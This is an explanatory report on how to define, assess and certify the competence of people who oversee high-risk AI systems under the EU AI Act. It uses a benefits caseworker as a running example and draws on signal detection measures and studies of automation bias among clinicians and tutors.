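# Specifying and certifying the competence of people who oversee high-risk AI

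## What the law requires of overseers and what it leaves open

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to monitor an AI system's output and giving them the power to accept, correct or override that output, or to stop the system. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires such oversight for AI systems classed as high-risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence", but the Act contains no method for determining who has it. Some professions have such methods for their own work. Teaching hospitals, for instance, hand tasks over to trainees one at a time, in units called entrustable professional activities.

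The Act bans a few uses of AI outright, and high-risk systems face the strictest rules among those it permits. A system can fall into this category in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product covered by one of them.

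Article 3, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines the two organisations involved. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act has no single word for the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", so this report calls them "overseers".

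A national benefits agency might, for example, buy a system that reads disability claim forms and medical reports and recommends an award or a refusal. A caseworker checks each recommendation before the claimant receives a decision. The company that built the system is the provider, the agency is the deployer and the caseworker is the overseer. If the agency had commissioned the system and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. The caseworker can accept a wrong recommendation (a miss) or reject a correct one (a false override), and either mistake can leave a disabled person without money.

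### The duties in Articles 14 and 26

Article 14, the Act's main provision on oversight, binds the provider. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems to deployers in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do the five things listed in paragraph 4(a) to (e).

Point (a) requires overseers to be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. If the benefits system reads typed medical reports well but handwritten ones badly, the caseworker needs to know that before she opens a file that contains a handwritten one. She also needs a way to notice patterns that no single file will show her, such as refusals for one illness doubling since last month.

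Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when they make decisions based on the system's recommendations, as the caseworker does. This is a weak requirement, because someone can define automation bias correctly in a quiz and still approve recommendations without checking them properly.

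Point (c) concerns interpreting the output correctly, and it mentions the interpretation tools and methods available. If the screen shows "refusal, 72%", the caseworker has to know what the number measures. It might be the estimated chance that the claim fails the legal criteria, or the share of similar claims that the agency refused in the past, some perhaps wrongly.

Point (d) requires that overseers be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker might set the recommendation aside and decide from the file, replace a refusal with an award, or undo a decision that has already gone out. The Act treats this as a power, but using it well takes skill, since a caseworker who overrode every output would make many false overrides.

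Point (e), the stop button provision, requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. What counts as safe depends on the setting. In a benefits office, it probably means that new claims queue for manual handling while existing payments continue.

All five points describe what the provider must make possible. A provider can meet them with a clear manual, a readable screen and a working override. Article 14 does not cover whether the caseworker reads the manual or ever uses the override.

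The article's fifth paragraph adds a check for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. Nor does it cover the benefits caseworker. It increases the number of overseers but does not specify how competent each must be.

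Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act defines none of these four terms. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrotechnical association, places this duty beside others in the same article, including the duty to suspend the system when risks or malfunctions arise. In the benefits agency, the caseworker is likely to be the person who must first notice a malfunction, so she needs competence beyond judging individual files.

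### The dates, and the weaker duty on AI literacy

None of this binds the agency yet. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The legislators' stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

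Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, which include the benefits system, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. If a system was on the market or in service before its date, the Act applies only once its design changes significantly. However, public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So if the agency starts using its system in early 2027 and the provider does not significantly change the design, the agency could lawfully wait until August 2030 to assign a competent overseer under the Act.

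Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, already applies. Since 2 February 2025 it has covered providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf, taking into account what these people already know, where they will use the system and on whom. Under the new text, organisations do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

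The European Parliament and Council explained the change in a recital, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. They wrote that stringent obligations would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller companies especially. Some of the work now passes to public bodies. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

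On a plain reading, the change to Article 4 does not loosen the competence requirement for overseers. The amending regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone, and general AI literacy is different from the competence to oversee a particular system. Under the old Article 4, a lawyer could argue that a "sufficient level" of literacy implied a level that an employee might fall short of. That argument is no longer available for literacy, but it can still be made for overseers because "necessary competence" implies a level, even though the Act does not state one. The Commission may yet describe that level, since the amended Article 96 gives it the task of writing guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight provisions.

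### The Spanish guide and the draft European standard

Regulators and standards committees have started to work out the details. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has come closest to a test. Its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) grew out of the country's pilot sandbox, where companies try out compliance together with the authorities. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA intends to revise it as the European standards and guidelines arrive. One of its two running examples, a system that grants aid to families at risk of social exclusion, is close to the caseworker's situation. The system should give the officials responsible plain-language information, including how accurate its predictions have been and how evenly it treats families with similar characteristics.

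Unlike Article 14, AESIA says that overseers must have proper training in the business process that the system supports, because they evaluate the output and take the final decision. For the caseworker, that means training in disability law and medical evidence as well as software. The agency also wants training plans for everyone who deals with the system, covering its design measures, its monitoring screens and the organisation's governance and risk management. Because high-risk systems are so critical, it recommends adding an "evaluation model" to the training to make sure that people have absorbed the concepts. It doesn't specify a pass mark or a certificate, and someone who has absorbed the concepts could still miss a wrong refusal.

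To counter automation bias, AESIA also suggests that providers build in a "forced error mode", which a deployer can use to test the judgement and possible overconfidence of the system's users. This resembles planting an error, a wrong output with a known correct answer, among an overseer's cases to see whether she catches it. It is the closest thing to a test of performance in these official texts, but the guide that suggests it is not binding.

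A European standard would carry more weight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as documents that translate legal requirements into technical specifications, which AI providers can use to demonstrate compliance. EN 18229-1 was expected to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, and VDE was still announcing the combined standard under that number in February 2026. However, the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Oversight has moved to a separate part, prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft).

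DIN, the German standards institute, released that part for comment on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with the public enquiry closing on 7 October. Publication could follow fairly quickly. Under an exceptional procedure for AI standards, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two European standards organisations can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If part 3 takes this route, objections to its treatment of competence would have to wait for a second edition.

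The draft's table of contents goes into more detail than the Act. It lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, one on training material for overseers, and one headed "Testing for automation bias". According to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the clause on automation bias may well concern how a provider tests its product on users rather than how an agency examines its caseworkers. Competence appears in only one heading, "Manual reviewer competency requirements", which is part of the rules for remote biometric identification. No heading mentions an examination, a pass mark or a certificate for overseers in general.

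VDE expected the standard to require providers to state in the instructions for use what competencies the deployer's overseers need. That would be progress, since the caseworker's agency would at least have a list. But the company selling the system would decide how competent those overseers must be, and a company that wants customers has some reason to keep the list short.

Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the risks, autonomy and context of each system, which is a reasonable argument against one common test of competence. AESIA's other running example is an insulin pump, and no single examination could suit both doctors who supervise doses and officials who grant family aid. These differences are a much weaker reason for having no test at all, because legislators could have required each deployer to set its own and keep the results. As the law stands, an inspector who asked the benefits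 agency for proof of competence might get only an attendance list.

### Training, competence, authorisation and certification

Training is instruction a person has received, and an attendance list is evidence of it. Competence is the ability to do a defined task to a defined standard, shown in performance. For the caseworker, the standard might be to catch an agreed share of wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right ones. She might meet it without any course after fifteen years on disability claims, or still fall short after three courses. Article 26(2) sensibly requires both training and competence, but an organisation that can document only the courses will be tempted to present them as proof of competence.

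Authorisation is an organisation's permission for a named person to oversee a named system within stated limits. The agency might authorise the caseworker to oversee renewals of existing awards and reserve first claims for a senior colleague. Authorisation differs from the "authority" in Article 26(2), which is the power to override or stop the system once she is in post. If the agency authorised her but required a manager's signature for every override, she would have very little authority.

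Certification is a formal statement that a person has met a published standard, made by a body answerable for that statement. Unlike an authorisation, which ends with the job, a certificate can go with the caseworker to another employer. ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify persons, already sets rules for running such a scheme, and CENELEC (2026) lists its new edition among its European standards. *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (iTeh Standards, 2025), a 26-page European draft for a different job, shows that standards committees can also write competence requirements for an occupation. The AI Act, the Spanish guide's advice on training and the headings of the draft oversight standard contain no equivalent requirements against which anyone could certify the caseworker.

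Whoever writes that standard will also need an assessment that people can trust, which means it must be reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which an assessment would give the same result with other assessors, with other cases or on other occasions. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports how people use the result. A multiple-choice test on Article 14 might rank the agency's caseworkers in the same order every time they took it, and still not help the agency find out which of them would notice a wrong refusal.

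## Turning the oversight job into observable skills

A standard for overseers has to start from a description of their work, since nobody can judge how well a person does a task until someone has defined it. An assessor can watch someone open a medical report and compare it with a recommendation, but she cannot observe qualities such as vigilance and critical thinking, so a list of those would be a poor starting point.

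### Analysing the job

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) provide a template for such a description in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They developed it from a 2025 seminar for researchers from several disciplines and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer is the work that the AI system does or supports, including the people who use the system and the rules they follow. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor that work and intervene to reduce its risks, along with their tools and procedures.

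In the benefits agency, the task layer contains the system's recommendation on each disability claim and the decision the caseworker makes from it within the agency's deadlines. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, meaning that a careful reading of the whole file would lead to the opposite decision. The oversight layer exists to catch those 20 before they reach a claimant and to find out why they occur.

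The caseworker works in both layers, because she decides claims with the system's help and checks whether that help is sound. Gaube and colleagues allow for this, since their layers contain roles and one person can hold several. But the roles can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates but also correct unfairness, which may mean inviting people who look less suitable. The caseworker faces a similar conflict if the benefits agency rewards her for the number of files she closes, because questioning a recommendation takes time she could spend closing files.

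The oversight layer usually has several levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at results over days or weeks and leads to changes such as retraining the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks the sound and the transcription errors for each applicant and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants and can stop the system. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness.

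The benefits system's trouble with handwritten medical reports calls for a similar division of labour. The caseworker can see that a report is handwritten, but only an analyst with access to all the agency's files can establish that claimants with handwritten reports are refused far more often than others with similar conditions. An assessor can fairly ask whether the caseworker reported the suspicious refusals she saw, but blaming her for missing the overall pattern would be testing her on information she never had.

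At each level, the overseer goes through the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Say the system recommends refusing a claim from a man with a spinal injury. While monitoring, the caseworker notices that his consultant's letter is handwritten and that the system's summary leaves it out. She assesses the risk and sees that if the letter describes limits on walking, a refusal would deny him a benefit he is entitled to. She decides not to rely on the recommendation until she has read the letter. After reading it, she intervenes by changing the refusal to an award, and she tells the analyst about the handwriting problem. She could fail at any of these steps, and the agency's statistics would not show which, because the same wrong refusal goes out whether she overlooks the letter, misjudges its importance, or understands it but doesn't dare to override the system.

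How skilled a caseworker has to be depends on what the agency wants from her. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, from easiest to hardest. The first is handover, where she takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, for instance when it returns a file as unreadable. For this she mainly needs to be able to decide claims unaided. The second is error detection, which requires her to find wrong recommendations that look like all the others. The third is synergy, where she and the system together perform better than either would alone, so she must also leave correct recommendations as they are. An agency that writes "human oversight" into its procedures without choosing among these aims has no basis for testing her competence.

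The template has a field for the overseers' abilities, but the hiring example shows that people may write little in it. The hiring manager's entry records her training in judging applicants and using the system, but not what she can do as a result. A separate entry leaves the choice to intervene to the overseers' training, duties and discretion, so an assessment based on these entries would be hard to fail.

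### Conditions for effective oversight

Skill is only part of what makes oversight work. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: something she can do will actually change the outcome.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
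- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

Sterz and colleagues take a competent person to be someone who knows what to do and is able to do it. They think competence makes the four conditions more likely to hold, and that an overseer is unlikely to be effective without it, but they deliberately don't make it a condition itself. A caseworker could therefore pass every test and still fail to protect claimants because her colleagues routinely ignore her overrides, and a run of wrong refusals from her desk does not prove that she lacks skill.

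The four conditions fit Article 14(4) of the AI Act fairly well. Sterz and colleagues match points (d) and (e), on overriding and stopping the system, with causal power and self-control. They match points (a) and (c), on understanding the system and interpreting its output, with epistemic access. Point (b), on awareness of automation bias, bears on both epistemic access and self-control. Sterz and colleagues find almost nothing in the article about intentions, and they object that it covers understanding the system's output but never mentions the input. That omission is serious in a benefits office, where the input is the medical evidence. A caseworker who knows exactly what "refusal, 72%" means still has to look at the file to find out whether the refusal is right.

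### Eight skills and the evidence for them

The caseworker uses eight skills in her loop. For each skill, an assessor needs a behaviour to observe, a record to consult later and a sign that the skill is missing. The last column of the table gives the closest point of Article 14(4) for each skill.

| Skill | What an assessor would see | Evidence that records it | Sign of its absence | Article 14(4) |
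|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the system's limits | She names the kinds of file on which the system does badly, such as those with handwritten reports | Her answers about real files, compared with the provider's list of known limits | She knows that the system is "98% accurate" but not where it fails | (a) |
| Seeking evidence independent of the output | She reads the medical report itself as well as the system's summary | Log of the documents she opened; notes that cite the report | She accepts within seconds, or her notes repeat the system's wording | (b), in part |
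| Detecting errors | She marks a wrong refusal as doubtful and points to the fact that the system missed | Her marks on files whose correct answer the assessor knows | Wrong recommendations pass without comment | (a), (c) |
| Leaving correct outputs alone | She checks an unusual but correct award and lets it stand | Her decisions on correct files mixed in with wrong ones | She overturns sound recommendations out of general distrust | (c), in part |
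| Noticing patterns across cases | She reports that three doubtful refusals this week involved the same illness | Dated reports to the analyst, with file numbers | She corrects the same fault repeatedly and tells nobody | (a) |
| Overriding or stopping | She replaces the recommendation, or halts the system by the agreed procedure | System log; a drill with the stop function | She voices doubts but accepts, or cannot find the stop function | (d), (e) |
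| Escalating under pressure | She refers a doubtful file upwards although her manager wants it closed today | Role-play; escalation records from busy weeks | Her escalations cease when the backlog grows | None |
| Recording reasons | She writes down the fact that decided the case, so that a colleague can check it | Case notes on accepted and overridden recommendations | "Agree with system", or no reason at all | None |

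This list of eight skills is a proposal based on an analysis of the job. Only a trial could show whether caseworkers who do well on all eight let fewer wrong decisions through. An assessor can test knowledge of the system's limits by asking questions, but to test the other skills she has to watch the caseworker do real or simulated work.

To score error detection, the assessor also has to know the right answers, which for unfairness depend on the chosen standard of fairness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that someone must select this standard before an overseer can detect departures from it. The agency might want equal refusal rates for claimants with mental illnesses and those with physical illnesses, or equal rates of wrong refusals. The same recommendations can meet one standard and violate the other, so the caseworker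 needs to know which one applies.

A badly designed requirement to record reasons can do harm. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding when they expect to have no good explanation. An agency that asks for reasons only when the caseworker disagrees with the system makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. It could remove much of that difference by also asking for a one-line explanation for a random sample of accepted recommendations.

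### Sensitivity and willingness to override

An overseer who rejects more outputs tends to catch more errors but also to overturn more correct outputs, so an assessor has to measure both skills together. The share of final decisions that are correct is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a caseworker who approves them all without reading them gets 98% of her decisions right and catches none of the errors.

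Langer and colleagues propose signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, as a better way to study how overseers detect errors. For the caseworker, the signal is a wrong recommendation. Her hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations she overrides. Her false override rate, F, is the share of correct recommendations she overrides.

The theory assumes that every file arouses some degree of suspicion in her. Wrong recommendations arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and she overrides whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, on the assumption that suspicion varies equally within both groups:

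d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. A reviewer with 80% hits and 10% false overrides has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12. A reviewer with 90% hits and 40% false overrides has a d′ of about 1.53. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrides wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate.

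Her threshold has a separate measure, the response bias:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c indicates reluctance to override and a negative c indicates readiness. Over 1,000 files, three reviewers might compare as follows.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct recommendations overridden, of 980 | Correct final decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | Undefined | Undefined |
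| 80% hits, 10% false overrides | 16 | 98 | 89.8% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 90% hits, 40% false overrides | 18 | 392 | 60.6% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Ranking reviewers by accuracy puts the person who does no checking at the top. Counting only the errors caught would favour the reviewer with a 90% hit rate, who catches two more errors because her threshold is low. If the reviewer with an 80% hit rate lowered her threshold until she also caught 90%, her false override rate would rise only to about 20%, half her colleague's.

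The agency needs to know whether a caseworker's sensitivity is too low or their threshold for overriding is too high, because the remedies differ. A caseworker with low sensitivity may need better information, more knowledge of medical evidence or practice in spotting errors. One whose threshold is too high may need only a clear rule about when to override, or for their manager to stop complaining about overrides.

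The choice of threshold is partly a policy question. If a miss and a false override counted as equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 would do best to override only about six files in 1,000. She would catch four of the 20 errors, wrongly overturn two correct recommendations and raise accuracy from 98% to a little over 98.2%. Measured by accuracy, she and the system would have achieved synergy, even though she would miss 16 of the system's errors.

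With 80% hits and 10% false overrides, she overturns about six correct recommendations for every error she catches. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false override. Lowering her threshold further, to reach 90% hits, would add 49 false overrides for each additional error caught. A false override may do little harm if it only sends the file to a colleague for a second look, but it is serious if it turns a rightful award into a refusal. The agency's leadership has to weigh these harms before anyone can set a pass mark.

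The formula also fails for a reviewer who overrides nothing, because z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, contains a standard correction that adds half a case to the number of hits and of false alarms, and one case to each total. With 20 wrong and 980 correct files, the caseworker who approves everything receives a corrected hit rate of 2.4% and false override rate of 0.05%. Her d′ is therefore about 1.3, even though she has not distinguished wrong files from correct ones. With equal numbers of wrong and correct files, her d′ would be zero, as it should be. An assessor who uses the correction should balance the two groups and report the raw counts beside the score.

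### Measures of appropriate reliance

Much of the research on AI-assisted decisions uses the term "appropriate reliance" for a closely related ability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, uses a definition in which people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Acting on it matters for oversight because a caseworker who recognises a wrong refusal but lets it through has not helped the claimant.

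*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that follows from it. An agency that asks its caseworkers how much they trust the system is therefore measuring their attitude, not their reliance. According to *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, which presents a performance-based assessment for decision-makers in organisations, the relevant criterion is whether people's reliance changes with the quality of the recommendation. A caseworker with moderate trust in the system might still accept good and bad recommendations at the same rate.

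Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines it as accepting any incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which requires people to record their own decision before they see the advice. Over-reliance then occurs only when a person changes a correct decision after seeing incorrect advice from the AI. Keeping the correct decision is correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, changing the decision is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start provide no information about the person's reliance.

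Suppose the caseworker misreads a medical report and decides to refuse the claim, and the system makes the same mistake. If she then accepts its recommendation, the broad definition counts this as over-reliance. The narrow definition doesn't, because she never gave up a better judgement. The broad count is better for deciding whether she may oversee the system, because it includes the errors she shares with the system, and the claimant loses the benefit in those cases too. The narrow count is more useful for explaining a poor result, because it can show whether she abandoned right answers to follow the system or never had them.

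*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection only to cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. It also reverses the labels, so that accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm. Reversing the labels doesn't change d′ and only flips the sign of c, but restricting the analysis to disagreements can change both figures. An agency therefore can't apply a pass mark from one study to scores calculated differently. Where the data contained no first decisions, the researchers estimated acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. That method gives group averages, so it wouldn't help an agency judge an individual caseworker.

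Asking for a first decision can also reduce anchoring, the tendency to notice mainly the evidence that agrees with an output seen first. Sterz and colleagues warn of this effect and suggest showing the system's output only after the overseer has made up her own mind. In daily work, the caseworker would then have to decide every claim herself, and the agency would lose much of the time it hoped to save. The extra time is easier to justify for a limited set of test files.

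### Existing lists of AI competences

Health care already has many lists of what clinicians who use AI should be able to do. Russell, Lovett Novak and colleagues (2023) developed an early list from interviews with 15 experts in 2021, published in *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals*. It has 25 subcompetencies in six domains, which include explaining what AI is, evaluating a tool's accuracy, safety and biases, and adapting to the changes it brings to a team's work. In *AI in the Health Sector*, Gazquez-Garcia, Sánchez-Bocanegra and Sevillano (2025) derived another list from a systematic review and called it "only a first proposal".

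Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues (2026), in *What the AI era doctor should know*, collected the proposals for what medical students should learn about AI. They extracted 564 statements from 54 sources in 22 countries and sorted them into seven domains, 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives. The theory and foundations of AI appear in 46 of the sources, and the critical appraisal of AI output appears in 35. Nine sources cover a model's performance, validation and error characteristics, which is the subject closest to error detection.

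When Hunt and colleagues removed the 24 opinion pieces from the 54 sources, all 37 competencies remained, so the list doesn't rest on opinion pieces alone. But agreement about what belongs on the list is not evidence that people who master it catch more errors. Two-thirds of the sources only proposed competencies, and eight described a pilot with an outcome evaluation.

*Clinical competency in the age of AI*, from Patient Safety Learning, summarises a white paper that criticises the content of such lists more directly. The white paper examined 23 frameworks and found that, for frontline staff, they largely limited the competences most important for patient safety to awareness statements. These competences include appraising AI recommendations, detecting biased outputs and escalating concerns. Clinicians were expected to understand what AI is, but the frameworks did not equip them to practise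 safely with it. The white paper also proposes its own framework, which gives it some reason to emphasise the gaps in others.

However, other reviews support the criticism. *AI literacy in undergraduate medical education* concludes that publications define AI literacy, or map it to a curriculum, more often than they assess it as performance. *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* finds that researchers mostly measure it by asking people to rate themselves. The most common questionnaire in that review has 12 items on a seven-point scale. A caseworker who wrongly believes she checks every recommendation carefully could score well on it.

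In *AI Competency*, Tsuei (2026) explains the pattern by noting that much of the discussion of AI has concentrated on listing competences, which is the first stage of medical educators' usual process. They then design training, choose assessment methods and set pass levels. The competences Tsuei lists as examples include "Explain how deep learning works" and "Understand best practices for data storage", but a caseworker could do both and still approve all 20 wrong recommendations.

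Awareness statements can be rewritten as observable skills. "Is aware of automation bias" becomes "reads the medical report before accepting a refusal", and "understands the system's limitations" becomes "decides from the documents when the report is handwritten". Tsuei also relays a long-standing criticism of competence-based training, that assessors end up measuring whatever is easy to measure. This applies to some of the evidence for the eight skills too. For example, a document log can show that the caseworker had a report open for two minutes, but not whether she read it.

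### Failures of time, interface and authority

An assessor who treats every miss as a lack of skill will blame some overseers for faults in their working conditions. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent an automated system from harming people. It says the cause is often inadequate implementation or a lack of control over the system.

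Time limits can affect how many errors an overseer catches. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to explore what overseers need from an interface, not to certify their skill. Still, scoring these experts on the errors they missed would have measured the effect of the time limit as much as their knowledge of the subject.

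The participants also wanted a clearer account of their responsibilities and more insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions. An employer or a provider has to supply these. Gaube and colleagues likewise distinguish between whether information is available and whether the overseer can detect and interpret it. If the caseworker doesn't read the consultant's letter because it is in another database that she cannot open, that is not evidence about her skill.

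Lack of authority can look like lack of knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These were the participants' own impressions, so the result does not prove that they knew less. But if a caseworker who needs a manager's signature for every override gives hesitant answers in an interview, her hesitation may reflect her lack of authority rather than a need for training.

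An assessor can often find out why a caseworker missed errors by changing the conditions. The assessor could give her files similar to those she got wrong, with ample time, all the documents on one screen and freedom to override without the signature rule. If she now catches the errors, the agency should look at her working conditions before sending her for training. Restoring the time limit, the usual screen and the signature rule one at a time would show which of them causes the problem. If she still misses the errors with the decisive letter open in front of her, she probably lacks the relevant knowledge or did not apply it.

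Assessors also learn more if the caseworker can mark a recommendation as doubtful without overriding it. If she marks a wrong refusal as doubtful but then accepts it, she has detected the error, and the assessor can ask why she went no further. She may have misunderstood the override rule, feared her manager's reaction or lacked the necessary permission. If the record contained only overrides, the assessor couldn't distinguish her from a colleague who noticed nothing.

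The caseworker eventually has to perform under ordinary conditions, because that is how claimants' decisions are made. A usable standard therefore specifies the time per file, the documents available and her powers, along with the expected hits and false overrides. If caseworkers who do well with ample time all miss most of the errors when given four minutes a file, the agency has to allow more time or process fewer claims.

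## Who catches AI errors: the evidence on expertise and training

Once an agency has described the skills it wants, it has to decide whom to appoint as overseers and what to teach them. It could pick its longest-serving caseworkers, send everyone on an AI course, or test the applicants and take the best. Experiments in medicine, passport control and education are relevant to each option. None of them involved benefits caseworkers, so the agency has to judge how far the results apply to them.

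### Knowledge of the subject

In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice to decide whether a ligament had ruptured, once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis and confidence on the screen. The researchers randomised the order and left two weeks between the rounds. Beforehand, they showed the clinicians examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely completely on the system, particularly when its confidence was low.

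The system raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut the clinicians' errors from about 1,020 to 290. In 132 of those 290 errors (45.5%), the AI diagnosis was wrong and the same clinician had read the scan correctly alone. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias, but some may be ordinary inconsistency. Nobody read the scans twice without AI, so there is no measure of how often clinicians change their minds anyway.

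Clinicians who knew more about knees were harder to mislead.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Scans per clinician read correctly alone but wrongly beside a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| 16 sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 3.1 |
| 15 clinicians from outside sports medicine | 79.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |

With the system's help, the clinicians from outside the field came within three percentage points of the experts' accuracy, but the system misled them almost three times as often as it misled the experts. The system was right on about 91% of the scans. Working alone, the experts did better than that and the outsiders did worse. Deferring to the system was therefore usually sensible for the outsiders, but it left them exposed to its errors on the other 9%.

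On the scans that the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right 77% of the time when working alone and 67% of the time when they could see its diagnosis. The benefits agency could check for a similar drop in accuracy by having caseworkers decide some files without the system, including files that the system gets wrong.

Expertise gave less protection in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was invented and its error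 rate was high, so these figures are a poor guide to what happens in a clinic. But they show that people with years of relevant experience can follow bad advice more than half the time.

Smaller medical studies report similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among student radiographers and by 4.3% among qualified ones. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that further training had a very strong protective effect among radiology residents, but the study included only 20 residents, who judged written cases rather than images.

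Outside medicine, the advantage of expertise looks smaller. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors also answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups didn't differ significantly on the same measure, so the tutors' background seems to have made them somewhat less likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

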